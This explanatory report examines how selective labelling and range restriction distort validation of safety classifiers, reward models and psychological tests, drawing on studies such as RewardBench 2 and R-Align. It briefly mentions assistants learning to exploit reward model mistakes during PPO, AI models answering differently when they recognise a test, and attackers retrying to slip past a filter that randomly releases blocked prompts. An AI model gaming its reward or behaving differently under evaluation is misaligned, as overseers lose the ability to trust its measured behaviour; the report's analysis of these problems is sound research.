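In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed a method for cases where unrecorded reasons influenced the selection, such as estimating what determines wages when only people with jobs have a wage. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) treats selective labels as the same kind of problem.

Heckman's method first uses data on everyone to fit an equation that predicts who works. It then adds a term calculated from that prediction to the wage equation, which is fitted only to those who work. The term stands for the average unrecorded advantage or disadvantage of people who got into the sample. If someone works although the first equation predicted that they were unlikely to, something unrecorded probably led them to work, and it may also affect their wage.

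The standard selection model assumes that the unrecorded influences on selection and outcome follow a joint bell curve. In practice, it also needs a variable that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome. Without one, the correction depends almost entirely on the bell-curve assumption. A company could create such a variable by raising or lowering its filter's threshold for randomly chosen accounts. But a company that can do this can usually run a random audit instead, which needs fewer assumptions. Selection models are therefore more useful for parts of the process that the company does not control, such as which users report a bad response.

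The heart study *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* shows how badly unrecorded reasons for testing can distort a model's predictions. The researchers trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms which emergency patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. The training patients had all had cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. Among patients who had the test, the AUC was between .740 and .770. Among untested patients, where the criterion was a major cardiac event within 30 days, it was between .381 and .478, worse than chance.

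Doctors' reasons for ordering catheterisation explain the drop. Some heart disease does not show on an ECG, and a doctor who sees a normal one orders catheterisation only if something else, such as the patient's symptoms, is worrying. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with serious disease, and a model trained on them learns to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign. The change of criterion could explain part of the drop. But among the same untested patients, models trained on a different group to detect kinds of heart attack that are often visible on an ECG reached .680 to .709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, reached only .310.

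A simulation in the same study examined whether weighting would help. Without weighting, the AUC among untested patients was .378. Weights based on the ECG signal alone did not change it, because they left out the symptoms that had led to the test. Weights based on the true chance of testing, which also depended on symptoms, raised it to .638.

Labels are more likely to mislead a classifier when people choose which conversations to review than when an automatic filter does, because the company can log everything the filter used. For example, moderators might open harmless-looking conversations only when the account has a history of abuse. A classifier trained on their labels, with access to the text but not the history, could learn that harmless-looking text is suspicious. No study of a safety classifier seems to have tested this.

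### Retraining on a filter's own output

The errors can grow if a company uses the labels to train its next filter, which then determines the next set of labels. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a single round of retraining on accepted cases alone can move a model as far from the right one as its permitted settings allow. Their proof uses a lender with two kinds of applicant, all of whom would repay. The lender's model rejects one kind, which makes up 90% of applicants. The lender sees repayments only from the other 10%, so retraining makes the model rely even more on the feature that sets them apart, and the new data can't correct the mistake.

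They also simulated a lender that received 100,000 applications in each of 400 rounds and retrained after every round. The lender's decisions changed the applicants' credit scores. When the lender retrained only on accepted applicants, it ended further from the solution that full information would have given than it did with their method, and reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. A doubly robust estimator, which combines weighting with predicted outcomes, diverged, possibly because a strict threshold violates its assumptions.

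Valdrighi and colleagues' method uses real outcomes for accepted applicants and a worst case for rejected ones. It limits the worst case by assuming that applicants with similar features have similar chances of repaying. By the end, the limits for rejected applicants averaged 16% and 24%, and the method performed almost as well as one that saw every outcome. The main tests treated the rate at which repayment chances change with applicants' features as known, although a lender cannot learn this rate from accepted applicants alone. In a further test, the researchers estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. The assumption that similar cases have similar outcomes may suit credit scores better than prompts, where changing one word can turn a harmless question into a dangerous one.

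Gao and colleagues tried several ways of retraining Pinterest's model on six months of stored production data. Each month they updated the model with 50,000 examples and tested it on the following month's data. If the lowest-scoring half of items had passed automatically, a model that was never updated would have missed an average of 21.7% of the bad items. Updating with a representative random sample lowered this to 17.7%. Updating with a mixture of representative, recent and uncertain examples, with a share of bad items close to the natural one, lowered it to 13.3%.

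In a separate test on the last month, a model retrained on its own mistakes missed 72% of the bad items. Passing half the items at random would miss only 50%, so this model ranked them worse than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute this to distorted labels, but a batch of a model's mistakes would train it to reverse its scores even if every label had been available, so selective labels may be only part of the cause.

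### Releasing and reading blocked requests

To learn how people would use a response, a company would have to let some harmful requests through. Suppose a service with the same mix of traffic receives 10 million prompts a day and releases 1% of the blocked ones at random. The assistant would receive about 1,890 prompts a day that the filter would have stopped, around 900 of them harmful. It might refuse many of these, but not all. Attackers could also exploit the policy by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of release, 69 attempts would give someone an even chance of getting through. Making the random choice once for each account would stop repeated attempts from the same account from helping, but an attacker could open more accounts.

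Doctors accept similar limits on what they can learn. De Groot and colleagues note that doctors consider it unethical to give low-risk patients an angiography for a suspected clot in the lung, because the procedure can cause serious complications. For the most dangerous requests, a company should likewise label stored prompts and generate responses in isolation, and accept that it will not learn what users would have done with the responses. It could reserve random release for categories where one harmful response does little damage, but the estimate would then cover only those categories.

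Privacy protections can also reduce the chance of review to zero. Under the contracts that Faulkner and colleagues described, for example, nobody may read a customer's traffic, so no weighting scheme can represent it. The company can audit customers who agree to review, but they may send different requests from those who refuse. Deleting blocked prompts quickly also protects users, but it makes a later audit impossible.

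Where the rules allow it, a language model can label prompts that people may not read, but small error rates matter when harm is rare. In the example, a model that wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless prompts as harmful would add 98 false cases to the 100 real ones in the allowed traffic. If the new classifier correctly allowed those 98, its measured recall would fall from 90% to 82%.

Having people label some prompts and a model label others creates another problem, which medical researchers call differential verification. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of suspected elbow fractures in which patients with a positive result on a simple movement test had an X-ray, while most of the others had only a follow-up call. The study had treated the two checks as equivalent. When De Groot and colleagues used only the X-rays and corrected for the missing ones, the share of negative results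 that were correct fell below the 97% that doctors wanted before ruling out a fracture. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for each kind of check. A company with human labels for blocked prompts and model labels for allowed ones could do this, but it would also need both labels on some prompts to measure how much they differ.

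## Reward models judged on narrow sets of responses and models

A company that doubts its safety classifier can have reviewers label more prompts. For a reward model, the outcome that matters is often the quality of a model trained with it, and each measurement of that quality requires a full training run. Studies that check reward models against training results therefore have very few data points, sometimes only six or seven.

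Validating a reward model can mean checking whether its scores put responses in the right order, in which case the data points are responses. It can also mean checking whether reward models with higher benchmark scores are more useful in training, in which case the data points are reward models. The range can be too narrow or too wide in either kind of sample.

### Two ways to use a reward model

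In best-of-N selection, an assistant writes N answers to a question, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. The assistant itself doesn't change. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses the reward model's scores to train the assistant. The assistant answers a batch of training prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes answers that scored better than expected slightly more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it started. The cycle then repeats with new answers, so the reward model influences which answers it scores next, and the assistant may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

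In both uses, the reward model has to compare answers that one assistant wrote to one prompt. Those answers are often more alike than the ones in a benchmark, which lowers the reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. If scores and quality follow a joint bell curve and correlate at .60, accuracy is 70%. If the spread of quality is then halved while the reward model's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to .35, as in the earlier example of direct restriction, and accuracy falls to 61% because the answers are harder to tell apart.

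### What went into RewardBench 2

To build RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used software to rate WildChat prompts and sort them by topic. They also inspected the prompts by hand and made sure none appeared in twenty widely used tests of language models. About 70% of the benchmark's prompts came from real chats. The benchmark has six sections: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In all but the last, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

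The team cut about 3,000 prompts to 1,865. The checks varied by section. Two AI judges had to agree about factual errors, small programs tested whether an answer had followed the instructions, and people read every mathematics item because automatic marking was unreliable.

The four-answer format requires one good answer and three bad ones, so it also excludes prompts that every model answers well or every model fails. Every item therefore contains a difference in quality, whereas in training an assistant may write sixteen answers to a prompt that are all right or all wrong. The benchmark probably has a wider range of quality within a prompt than training does, although no one seems to have measured the difference.

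To get enough unsafe answers for the safety section, the team used twelve models, including one with intentionally low safety and one with only half a billion parameters. The best reward models score about 97% on this section and 98% on the section that tests staying on topic, where the team produced the bad answers by altering the question. The best score is 66% on the section that tests following precise instructions, where the mistakes arose naturally and all four answers came from the same model. The lower score may be because natural errors from a single model are harder to spot, but the tasks also differ. In the factual section, drawing all four answers from one model instead of several did not clearly change the difficulty, and reward models' scores on the two versions correlated above .85.

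### Predicting the results of selection and training

For 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of .87 between the benchmark score and results in best-of-16 selection. They had dropped stronger assistants from this experiment, so the .87 describes selection among the varied answers of a fairly weak assistant, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The correlation would probably be lower for a company with a stronger assistant, because the assistant's answers would vary less.

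PPO takes much more compute, and the team ran it with 17 reward models. Twelve were built on the same family of models as the assistant and trained on data that included the prompts used in PPO. The team calls these "on-policy", but this report calls them "matched" because "on-policy" also describes the assistant's own responses. The team made three of the twelve deliberately bad by training them on preference data with flipped labels. The other five reward models were mismatched. Three were built on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and two were trained only on preferences about other prompts. Before PPO training, the assistant averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

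The team published the results for each reward model, which give these correlations with the benchmark score:

| Reward models included | Number | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched and usable | 9 | .71 | −.26 |
| Matched, including the three with flipped labels | 12 | .93 | .88 |
| Mismatched | 5 | .97 | −.94 |
| All usable | 14 | .65 | −.72 |
| All | 17 | .91 | .72 |

Among the nine usable matched reward models, benchmark score and PPO result correlate at −.26, so models with higher scores tended to give slightly worse PPO results. Including the three broken models raises the correlation to .88, and adding only the least bad of them raises it to .65. These increases are an example of range enhancement, with reward models as the data points.

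The standard deviation of benchmark scores among the nine is 31% of that among all twelve. If a psychologist saw only the nine and used this ratio to correct for direct range restriction, the correlation would go from −.26 to −.65, even though it is +.88 among all twelve. The correction formula can strengthen a correlation but can't change its sign.

Nine reward models are too few to show whether the correlation is positive or negative. The 95% confidence interval around −.26 runs from about −.79 to +.49, and after correction it runs from −.97 to +.88. The PPO results also span only 59.5 to 60.7, and much of that variation may be chance. Two of the nine reward models are listed with the same base model, data and training settings, so they presumably differ only in their random seed. One led to a PPO result of 59.5 and the other to 60.3, a gap equal to two-thirds of the full range.

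A larger sample might not make the correction accurate, because the relationship between benchmark scores and PPO results is not linear. The three broken reward models have benchmark scores of 6, 22 and 41, and their PPO results are 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4. Above a benchmark score of about 50, the results level off near 60. A formula that assumes a linear relationship predicts a correlation of about +.50 among the nine, just above the top of the confidence interval.

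For best-of-16, the correction seems to work, raising the correlation among the nine from .71 to .96, close to the actual .93 among the twelve. But the .71 depends heavily on the reward model with the lowest score on both measures, and without that model the correlation is .35.

A developer choosing among good reward models would never consider one trained on flipped labels, so only the range of the nine matters. Within that range, the benchmark does not reliably predict PPO performance, and the choice makes little difference to the average result anyway. The .88 does suggest that the benchmark can detect a badly broken reward model, such as one whose labels were reversed by a bug. Malik and colleagues similarly describe the benchmark as a rough signal at the low end and PPO performance as quickly saturating above it.

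The problem is bigger for a developer who downloads reward models from a public ranking, because the five mismatched ones average 69 on the benchmark, against 61 for the nine, but all five gave worse PPO results than any of the nine. One of the five had the highest benchmark score of all, yet it left the assistant at 54.5, barely above its starting point. The gap remained when the team reran PPO with these reward models and a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model.

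Range restriction doesn't explain this, since the benchmark scores include the highest in the study and the PPO results vary more than they do among the nine. The reward models differ in how well they suit the assistant, which the benchmark does not measure. The −.94 among the five mostly reflects the two kinds of mismatch. The three built on a different model score higher on the benchmark and do worse in PPO than the two trained on other prompts. The team advises copying the method behind a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own assistant, instead of using the downloaded reward model.

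Four other benchmarks do no better. Among the nine, their scores correlate with PPO results at between −.44 and +.12. These correlations all use the same nine PPO results, so they share any chance variation in those results.

### A narrow range or a poor measure?

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing the better of two answers. Such a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. The study therefore compared the usual label accuracy with a fidelity score, which counts a verdict only if it is right and the reasoning matches a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference explanations and judged whether the reasoning matched them. Its judgements agreed closely with people's on a sample of 53.

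They trained the same assistant, Qwen3-8B, with each reward model and compared its average result on eight tests with that reward model's benchmark scores. On HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs with human preferences, label accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76% and correlated .37 with the assistant's results, while the fidelity score correlated .95.

One reward model, RRM-32B, accounts for most of the shortfall in the .37 correlation, rather than the narrow range of accuracy. The published scores imply that the comparison included seven reward models. RRM-32B's accuracy of 74.7% was in the middle of the range, yet the assistant trained with it got much worse while its reward kept rising. Removing RRM-32B leaves the range of accuracy unchanged but raises accuracy's correlation to .81 and lowers the fidelity score's to .90. On two other benchmarks, the correlations without RRM-32B are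 about .65 for label accuracy and .81 and .92 for fidelity.

So fidelity still predicts better, but by a smaller margin than .95 against .37 suggests. It also revealed a problem with RRM-32B that accuracy did not. RRM-32B's reasoning failed to match the reference in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B, which had nearly the same accuracy and improved the assistant. The narrow range does contribute, because a single exception can obscure the trend when all the accuracies are within four points of each other. The exception would have had less influence if the sample had also included some very inaccurate reward models.

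Lai and colleagues trained their own reward models, which allow a more direct comparison. They rewarded one version for correct verdicts and another for correct verdicts with sound reasoning.

| Size of reward model | What training rewarded | Label accuracy | Fidelity score | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Verdict only | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | Verdict and reasoning | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
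| 14 billion parameters | Verdict only | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14 billion parameters | Verdict and reasoning | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

At each size, label accuracy hardly changes, but the assistant gains more than two points. A restricted range of accuracy could not produce that gain. There are only two comparisons, and the random seed alone may have moved PPO results by 0.8 points in the RewardBench 2 experiments. Still, the comparisons favor a better measure over a restricted range as the explanation.

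### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Label accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that gives two answers .51 and .50 is as accurate as one that gives them .90 and .10, if the first answer is better. The size of the gap has no effect in best-of-N selection, because the better answer is selected either way. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the gap can matter a great deal in training.

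Reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the answers the assistant is likely to write to a prompt. PPO and similar algorithms compare each answer's score with the average. If all the likely answers score about the same, the differences from the average are small, and each step changes the assistant very little. The proof also shows that the steps can't suddenly become large, because low reward variance makes the higher-order derivatives of the training objective small too. The minimum time for a given improvement grows in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum ten times longer.

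A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore improve an assistant more slowly than an inaccurate one. Razin and colleagues tested this on an assistant with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences, so they could calculate the "true" quality of any answer. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs written by the assistant (on-policy) and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from other models (off-policy). They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. All the scores were on the same scale.

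| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the assistant's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | .63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | .62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | .56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | .44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | .31 | 59% | 76% |
| Squeezed copy of ArmoRM | .11 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed copy was perfectly accurate, but it improved the assistant more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance correlated .83 with the gain in true quality, while accuracy on UltraFeedback correlated −.51. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with that gain, at .94.

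The negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful. The sample includes an artificial reward model with perfect accuracy and very low variance. This model influences the correlation as much as the three broken reward models did in the RewardBench 2 data. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship between accuracy and improvement depends on which reward models a study includes. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because an assistant trained with an inaccurate reward model stops improving sooner and may get worse. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise correspondingly.

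Low reward variance and range restriction both involve scores that are too close together, but they need different remedies. Range restriction distorts an evaluation, and a more varied sample of responses can fix it without changing the reward model. Low reward variance slows training, so adding terrible answers to the test set will widen the spread of scores, but the assistant will learn no faster unless it writes such answers. The two problems can occur together when an assistant's answers are alike, because the reward model then has few differences to detect, and evaluators find it hard to measure how well it detects them.

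Reward variance also depends on the assistant. In the second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several assistants with four public reward models. The best reward model differed from one assistant to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every assistant. Low reward variance might help explain why the mismatched reward models did so badly in the RewardBench 2 experiments, but that is a guess.

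### Testing on the assistant's own answers

The accuracy figures in the table also show that a reward model's ranking can depend heavily on whose answers are used to test it. A developer who tested the five trained reward models only on UltraFeedback would rank the one with no on-policy training first or nearly first, but it comes last on the assistant's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind, accurate on other models' answers but not on the assistant's, worked poorly for training the assistant.

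The reward model trained on an equal mixture of both kinds of pair was 76% accurate on UltraFeedback but only 64% accurate on the assistant's answers. Range restriction may explain the gap, because answers from several models probably differ more in quality than answers from one, which would make them easier to rank. Confirming this would require comparing the spread of true quality in the two sets.

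Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a theoretical reason to prefer the assistant's own answers. They prove, for a simplified model with a single prompt, that wrong scores have little effect on training if they concern answers the assistant almost never writes. Ordinary accuracy counts those errors in full. A benchmark with many answers from deliberately unsafe models may therefore penalise a reward model for mistakes that would hardly matter in training a well-behaved assistant. (They could still matter if a developer used the reward model to check other models' output.)

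Some reward model errors help training. Suppose an assistant often writes a mediocre answer and seldom writes an excellent one. Because the mediocre answer is frequent and scores above the current average, training can make it even more common, and the assistant can stay stuck on it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score steers the assistant away from it. Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do in training. These usually correlated better with the trained model's performance than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

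### Better benchmarks, few reward models

A reward model tested on personal preferences can often pick the preferred answer by choosing the better-written one. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately narrowed the range of general quality to prevent this. For each pair, an AI model wrote a chosen answer that met a particular user's stated wishes and a rejected answer that avoided them. Human raters gave the rejected answers between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, not far below the chosen ones, but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's wishes. The benchmark therefore restricts the range of general quality but greatly widens the range of how well answers meet the user's wishes, where real answers would more often fall in between.

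Ma and colleagues say accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer an assistant. Its rank correlation with results was .26 for best-of-16 and .37 for PPO, compared with .03 to .14 for two older benchmarks. But the study tested only six reward models, and six models in random order would reach .37 or more about a quarter of the time. The study measured each model's accuracy precisely, with narrow confidence intervals based on roughly a thousand pairs per topic. Whether the correlation would hold for other reward models is a separate question, for which the sample size is six.

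Other recent work also finds that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a reward model works in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which used creative writing as its test case, reward models that reason before judging were more accurate on fixed test sets than those that don't, at every size studied, but they often did worse when used in training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a reward model for step-by-step reasoning that had only moderate accuracy on a standard benchmark but came first in four of six practical tasks. Those tasks involved guiding a model's answers without retraining it, so although accuracy predicted best-of-16 selection well in RewardBench 2, it may not predict every use of that kind.

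Clean test sets can also miss weaknesses unrelated to the range of quality. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes pairs of answers, introduces realistic changes such as typing errors in the prompt or a different format in the answers, and measures how much the reward model's confidence in the better answer falls. Since each pair is compared with itself, the drop can't come from a different mix of easy and hard pairs.

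Researchers who evaluate machine translation have dealt with similar problems for longer. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) points out that they test automatic metrics separately on individual translations and on whole translation systems, because a metric can do well on one and badly on the other. He suggests that reward model benchmarks should also check whether the size of a score difference is meaningful, which accuracy doesn't measure. He also warns that biases in an evaluation become more noticeable as the systems being tested improve and become harder to tell apart. He cites a finding that a reward model's performance where it is weakest predicts training results better than its average performance does.

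Even with better measures, current studies include too few reward models to settle the question. A study would need about 29 reward models, all good enough for a developer to consider using, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .50. It would also need repeated training runs with different random seeds to show how much of the variation in results is due to chance. A developer who can't wait for such a study can sample answers from the assistant they plan to train, have people rank them, and measure each candidate reward model's accuracy and reward variance on those answers before starting a training run.

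## How motivation changes validity in studies of people

Range restriction depends on which cases end up in a validation sample. Test-takers' motivation is a separate source of distortion, because people may answer differently depending on what the result is for. An employee who takes a hiring test only to help the company validate the test gains nothing from a high score, and may try less hard than an equally able applicant. Some AI models may also answer differently when they recognise a test.

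Applicants, by contrast, are tempted to make themselves look good. They can't fake a high score on an arithmetic test, but they can pick the answer an employer would like on a questionnaire that asks whether they finish what they start. Psychologists call this impression management. A predictive study may therefore collect flattering answers, while the risk in a concurrent study is that people may answer carelessly.

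### When effort changes a correlation

Suppose low motivation lowers every employee's score by five points. The differences between employees stay the same, so the test's validity, meaning its correlation with job performance, doesn't change. The employer could still set the wrong pass mark. If it sets the mark at the employees' average, and applicants score half a standard deviation higher because they try harder, 69% of applicants will pass instead of half.

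The correlation changes when some people try harder than others. In a simple model, a score is the sum of a trait with a variance of 1 and effort with a variance of .5, and the two are unrelated. The trait correlates .50 with job performance, which also has a variance of 1. The variance of the scores is then 1.5. If effort on the test has nothing to do with performance at work, it only adds noise:

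r = .50 / √1.5 = .41

But people who try hard on a test that doesn't matter to them may also be the ones who work hard. If effort correlates .50 with performance, it adds .50 × √.5 = .35 to the covariance between score and performance:

r = (.50 + .35) / √1.5 = .70

Uneven effort can therefore make a test a worse or better predictor of performance than the trait it is supposed to measure. When effort correlates about .16 with performance, the two effects cancel and validity is .50. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011), which its authors have since retracted, describes the same two possibilities. According to the paper, motivation weakens the link between IQ and later success if it is unrelated to lasting traits that help people, and strengthens the link if it comes from traits such as competitiveness that also lead to success.

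An employer wants to know how the test will work on applicants. Suppose nearly all of them try hard, so their effort has a variance of only .1.

| Correlation between effort and performance | Validity among employees (effort variance .5) | Validity among applicants (effort variance .1) |
|---|---|---|
| .00 | .41 | .48 |
| .16 | .50 | .52 |
| .30 | .58 | .57 |
| .50 | .70 | .63 |

In the first row, a study of employees would underestimate the test's validity for applicants, and in the last row it would overestimate it. Any general correction for low motivation requires knowing how effort relates to the criterion, which employers rarely measure.

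### Do applicants try harder?

Psychologists assumed for decades that applicants try harder on tests than employees do. Smith (1997), in *An Examination of Test-Taking Attitudes and Response Distortion on a Personality Test*, credits Arvey, Strickland and colleagues (1990) with the first direct evidence. Arvey's team wrote a questionnaire with nine scales, including effort, concentration and belief in tests, and compared the answers of 301 applicants and 179 employees. The applicants scored higher on seven of the nine scales. They reported more effort and preparation, and were more likely to think the results would affect them.

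According to Duckworth and colleagues, applicants report motivation that is 0.92 standard deviations higher, on average, than employees report. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average applicant reports more motivation than about 82% of employees. The real gap may be smaller, because applicants have a reason to exaggerate their effort. Duckworth and colleagues also point out that people usually rate their motivation after the test, so the rating may reflect how well they think they did.

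Arvey and colleagues found that people with more positive attitudes did slightly better on the tests. Among the 179 employees, who were highway workers, adding attitudes to three mechanical and mathematical tests also seemed to improve the prediction of job performance. That would fit if people who try harder on the test also try harder at work. But many workers left the questionnaire blank or had no rating from their supervisor, and Arvey and colleagues drew no firm conclusion.

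In an older experiment that fits the opposite case, Jennings (1953) gave supervisors an ability test and told some that it was for research and others that it was a basis for promotion. According to Smith, the promotion group had higher average scores, and their scores correlated more strongly with their job performance. This could happen if only some of the research group tried, for reasons unrelated to how well they did their jobs.

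The results for personality tests are mixed. Schmit and Ryan (1992) had 157 students pretend to be applicants, with small cash prizes for the best results. The personality test predicted grades worst among the students with the most positive attitudes towards testing, perhaps because they chose answers that would make them look good. Among the 269 employees in *Test-Taking Motivation and Personality Test Validity*, steadfastness scores predicted the criterion better when motivation was higher, but conscientiousness scores predicted it only when motivation was low. The sample is small for comparing correlations at different levels of motivation, so either result could be partly due to chance. In Smith's own study, employees' attitudes towards the test made no difference to its validity.

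### Paying people to try

Researchers can test how motivation affects scores without relying on self-reported effort by randomly assigning who is offered a reward. Duckworth and colleagues combined such experiments across 46 samples, with 2,008 people in total. Rewards raised IQ scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or about 10 IQ points. Large rewards appeared to raise them by 1.63 standard deviations and small ones by 0.16. The average gain was 0.94 standard deviations in samples with below-average IQ and 0.26 in the others.

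These figures no longer stand because they include data from an experiment that has been retracted. The psychologist Stephen Breuning reported in 1978 that rewards such as record albums and portable radios raised IQ scores. A US government investigation found in 1987 that he had fabricated results in other work, and the journal eventually retracted the 1978 article, as Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) describes. When Duckworth and colleagues removed his data, the average effect shrank but remained statistically significant. However, all four of their tests for publication bias now found signs of it, compared with only one before, so experiments with disappointing results had probably gone unpublished.

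Adjusting for this bias reduced the estimate to 0.16 standard deviations, about 2.4 IQ points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Duckworth and colleagues retracted the whole article in May 2025, although the problem did not affect its second half, a study of 251 boys.

The adjusted figure agrees with newer experiments. Bates and Gignac (2022) offered money to people taking ability tests in three randomised experiments with about 1,200 participants. The combined effect was 0.17 standard deviations, and larger payments did not raise scores more than smaller ones.

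Low effort can reduce validity even when its average effect on scores is small, because validity depends on how much the effect varies from person to person. If everyone in an unpaid group scores 0.17 standard deviations too low, validity is unchanged. But suppose nine people in ten do their best and the tenth clicks through the questions, losing 1.7 standard deviations. The average loss is still 0.17, but in the model the losses now have a variance of .26. If they are unrelated to performance, validity falls from .50 to .45. To distinguish these cases, the experiments would have to report how the spread of scores changed, as well as the average.

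*Is trying harder enough* goes further and argues that effort has no effect on ability scores. In its first study, 393 adults took a 90-second reasoning test. The effort they reported afterwards correlated .24 with their scores, but the effort they promised beforehand correlated only .03. The paper's explanation is that people who feel they did well conclude that they tried hard.

Two experiments followed, with 500 and 1,237 adults recruited online. Everyone took a spatial reasoning test twice, and a randomly chosen group could earn £2 by improving on their first score. The offer increased the effort people said they would make. Dividing its effect on scores by its effect on effort estimates how much scores rise for each standard deviation of extra effort. This method, called instrumental variables, assumes that the offer affects scores only through effort. The estimate was .04 in the smaller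 experiment and .27 in the larger one.

Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, but both are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from −.07 to .62 in the larger experiment, and the published test statistics imply an interval of roughly −.5 to .6 in the smaller one. The results are compatible with either no effect or a substantial one, so the paper's conclusion that any effect is negligible or absent is too strong. Online workers' approval records also affect their access to future work, so many participants may have been trying hard even without the £2. The experiments are stronger evidence against the original effect of 0.64 than for an effect of zero.

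In Duckworth's work, only the study of boys tested validity directly. Observers watched 15 minutes of video of each boy taking an IQ test and rated how motivated he seemed. The researchers then compared how well IQ predicted later outcomes with and without adjusting for the traits behind that motivation.

| Outcome | Variance explained by IQ scores | Variance explained after allowing for motivation |
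|---|---|---|
| School performance in adolescence | 40.1% | 31.0% |
| Total years of education | 15.2% | 11.1% |
| Employment in adulthood | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| Criminal convictions by age 26 | 3.2% | 0.5% |

This evidence suggests that differences in motivation inflated the validity of the IQ scores, especially for employment and crime. The boys with lower IQs seemed less motivated and varied more in motivation, so the problem may be smaller among university students. But the observers, like people who rate their own effort, could have mistaken low ability for poor motivation, since a boy who finds the questions too hard may fidget or give up. Adjusting for motivation would then remove some of the ability that the test was meant to measure.

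### Leaving out people who did not try

Much of the research on low effort comes from universities that evaluate their teaching by testing students. *The Influence of Student Disengagement* (2025) notes that some students make little effort on questionnaires and knowledge tests because the results have no consequences for them. *Low examinee effort in low-stakes assessment* (Wise and DeMars, 2005) reviewed earlier studies and found that low motivation was associated with substantially lower scores.

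One remedy is motivation filtering, which removes the data of people who did not try. Alahmadi and DeMars (2024), in *Comparing examinee-based and response-based motivation filtering methods in remote low-stakes testing*, applied it to tests that students took remotely in spring 2021. They either excluded students who had finished too quickly or used a statistical model to filter out individual answers that showed little effort. They tried six versions of these methods and compared the results with the scores of earlier students who had taken the tests in person. The comparison supported filtering with every method, but it did not test how well the scores predict anything else.

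In the model, filtering out the people who tried least moves validity closer to .50, the trait's correlation with performance in the whole group, whether differences in effort had lowered or raised it. If a researcher could measure effort perfectly and dropped the half of the sample that tried least, validity would rise from .41 to .46 when effort is unrelated to performance, and fall from .70 to .63 when effort and performance correlate at .50.

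Filtering out people who make little effort is also a form of selection. If able people tend to try harder, it removes mostly people with low ability and so restricts the range of ability in the sample. Researchers who filter should therefore report the results with and without the excluded people, and compare the spread of scores.

### Applicants who exaggerate

People can change their scores on a questionnaire if they want to. Smith describes a study by Hough and colleagues (1990) in which 245 soldiers completed a questionnaire about their background under different instructions. On average, they scored higher when trying to get selected by the Army than when answering honestly, and lower when trying to get rejected. This shows what people can do on request, but actual applicants may exaggerate less.

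The effort model applies to exaggeration too. If all applicants raise their scores by the same amount, validity stays the same. If some exaggerate more than others, the effect depends on whether exaggeration is related to performance. In a sales job, for example, the ability to make a good impression might be useful, so validity could rise. Exaggeration can also narrow the range of scores, because questionnaires have a maximum score. People whose honest answers would already score high have little room to exaggerate, so if everyone else moves up towards them, scores bunch together near the top.

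Douglas, McDaniel and Snell (1996) asked about half of 600 students to answer two questionnaires honestly and the rest to fake their answers. Employers rated the job performance of 208 of the students. According to Smith, questionnaire scores correlated .15 with performance in the honest group and −.09 in the faking group. If the 208 ratings were evenly divided between the groups, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the evidence that faking destroys validity is weaker than it appears from the two correlations.

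In the same study, when fakers made up 25% of the sample, they took nine of the ten highest scores. Validity was still about .20 across the whole sample, but it was almost zero among the fakers. An employer with ten vacancies hires from the top, so who gets the highest scores matters more to it than overall validity. A test can keep a respectable correlation with performance and still give most of the jobs to people who exaggerated.

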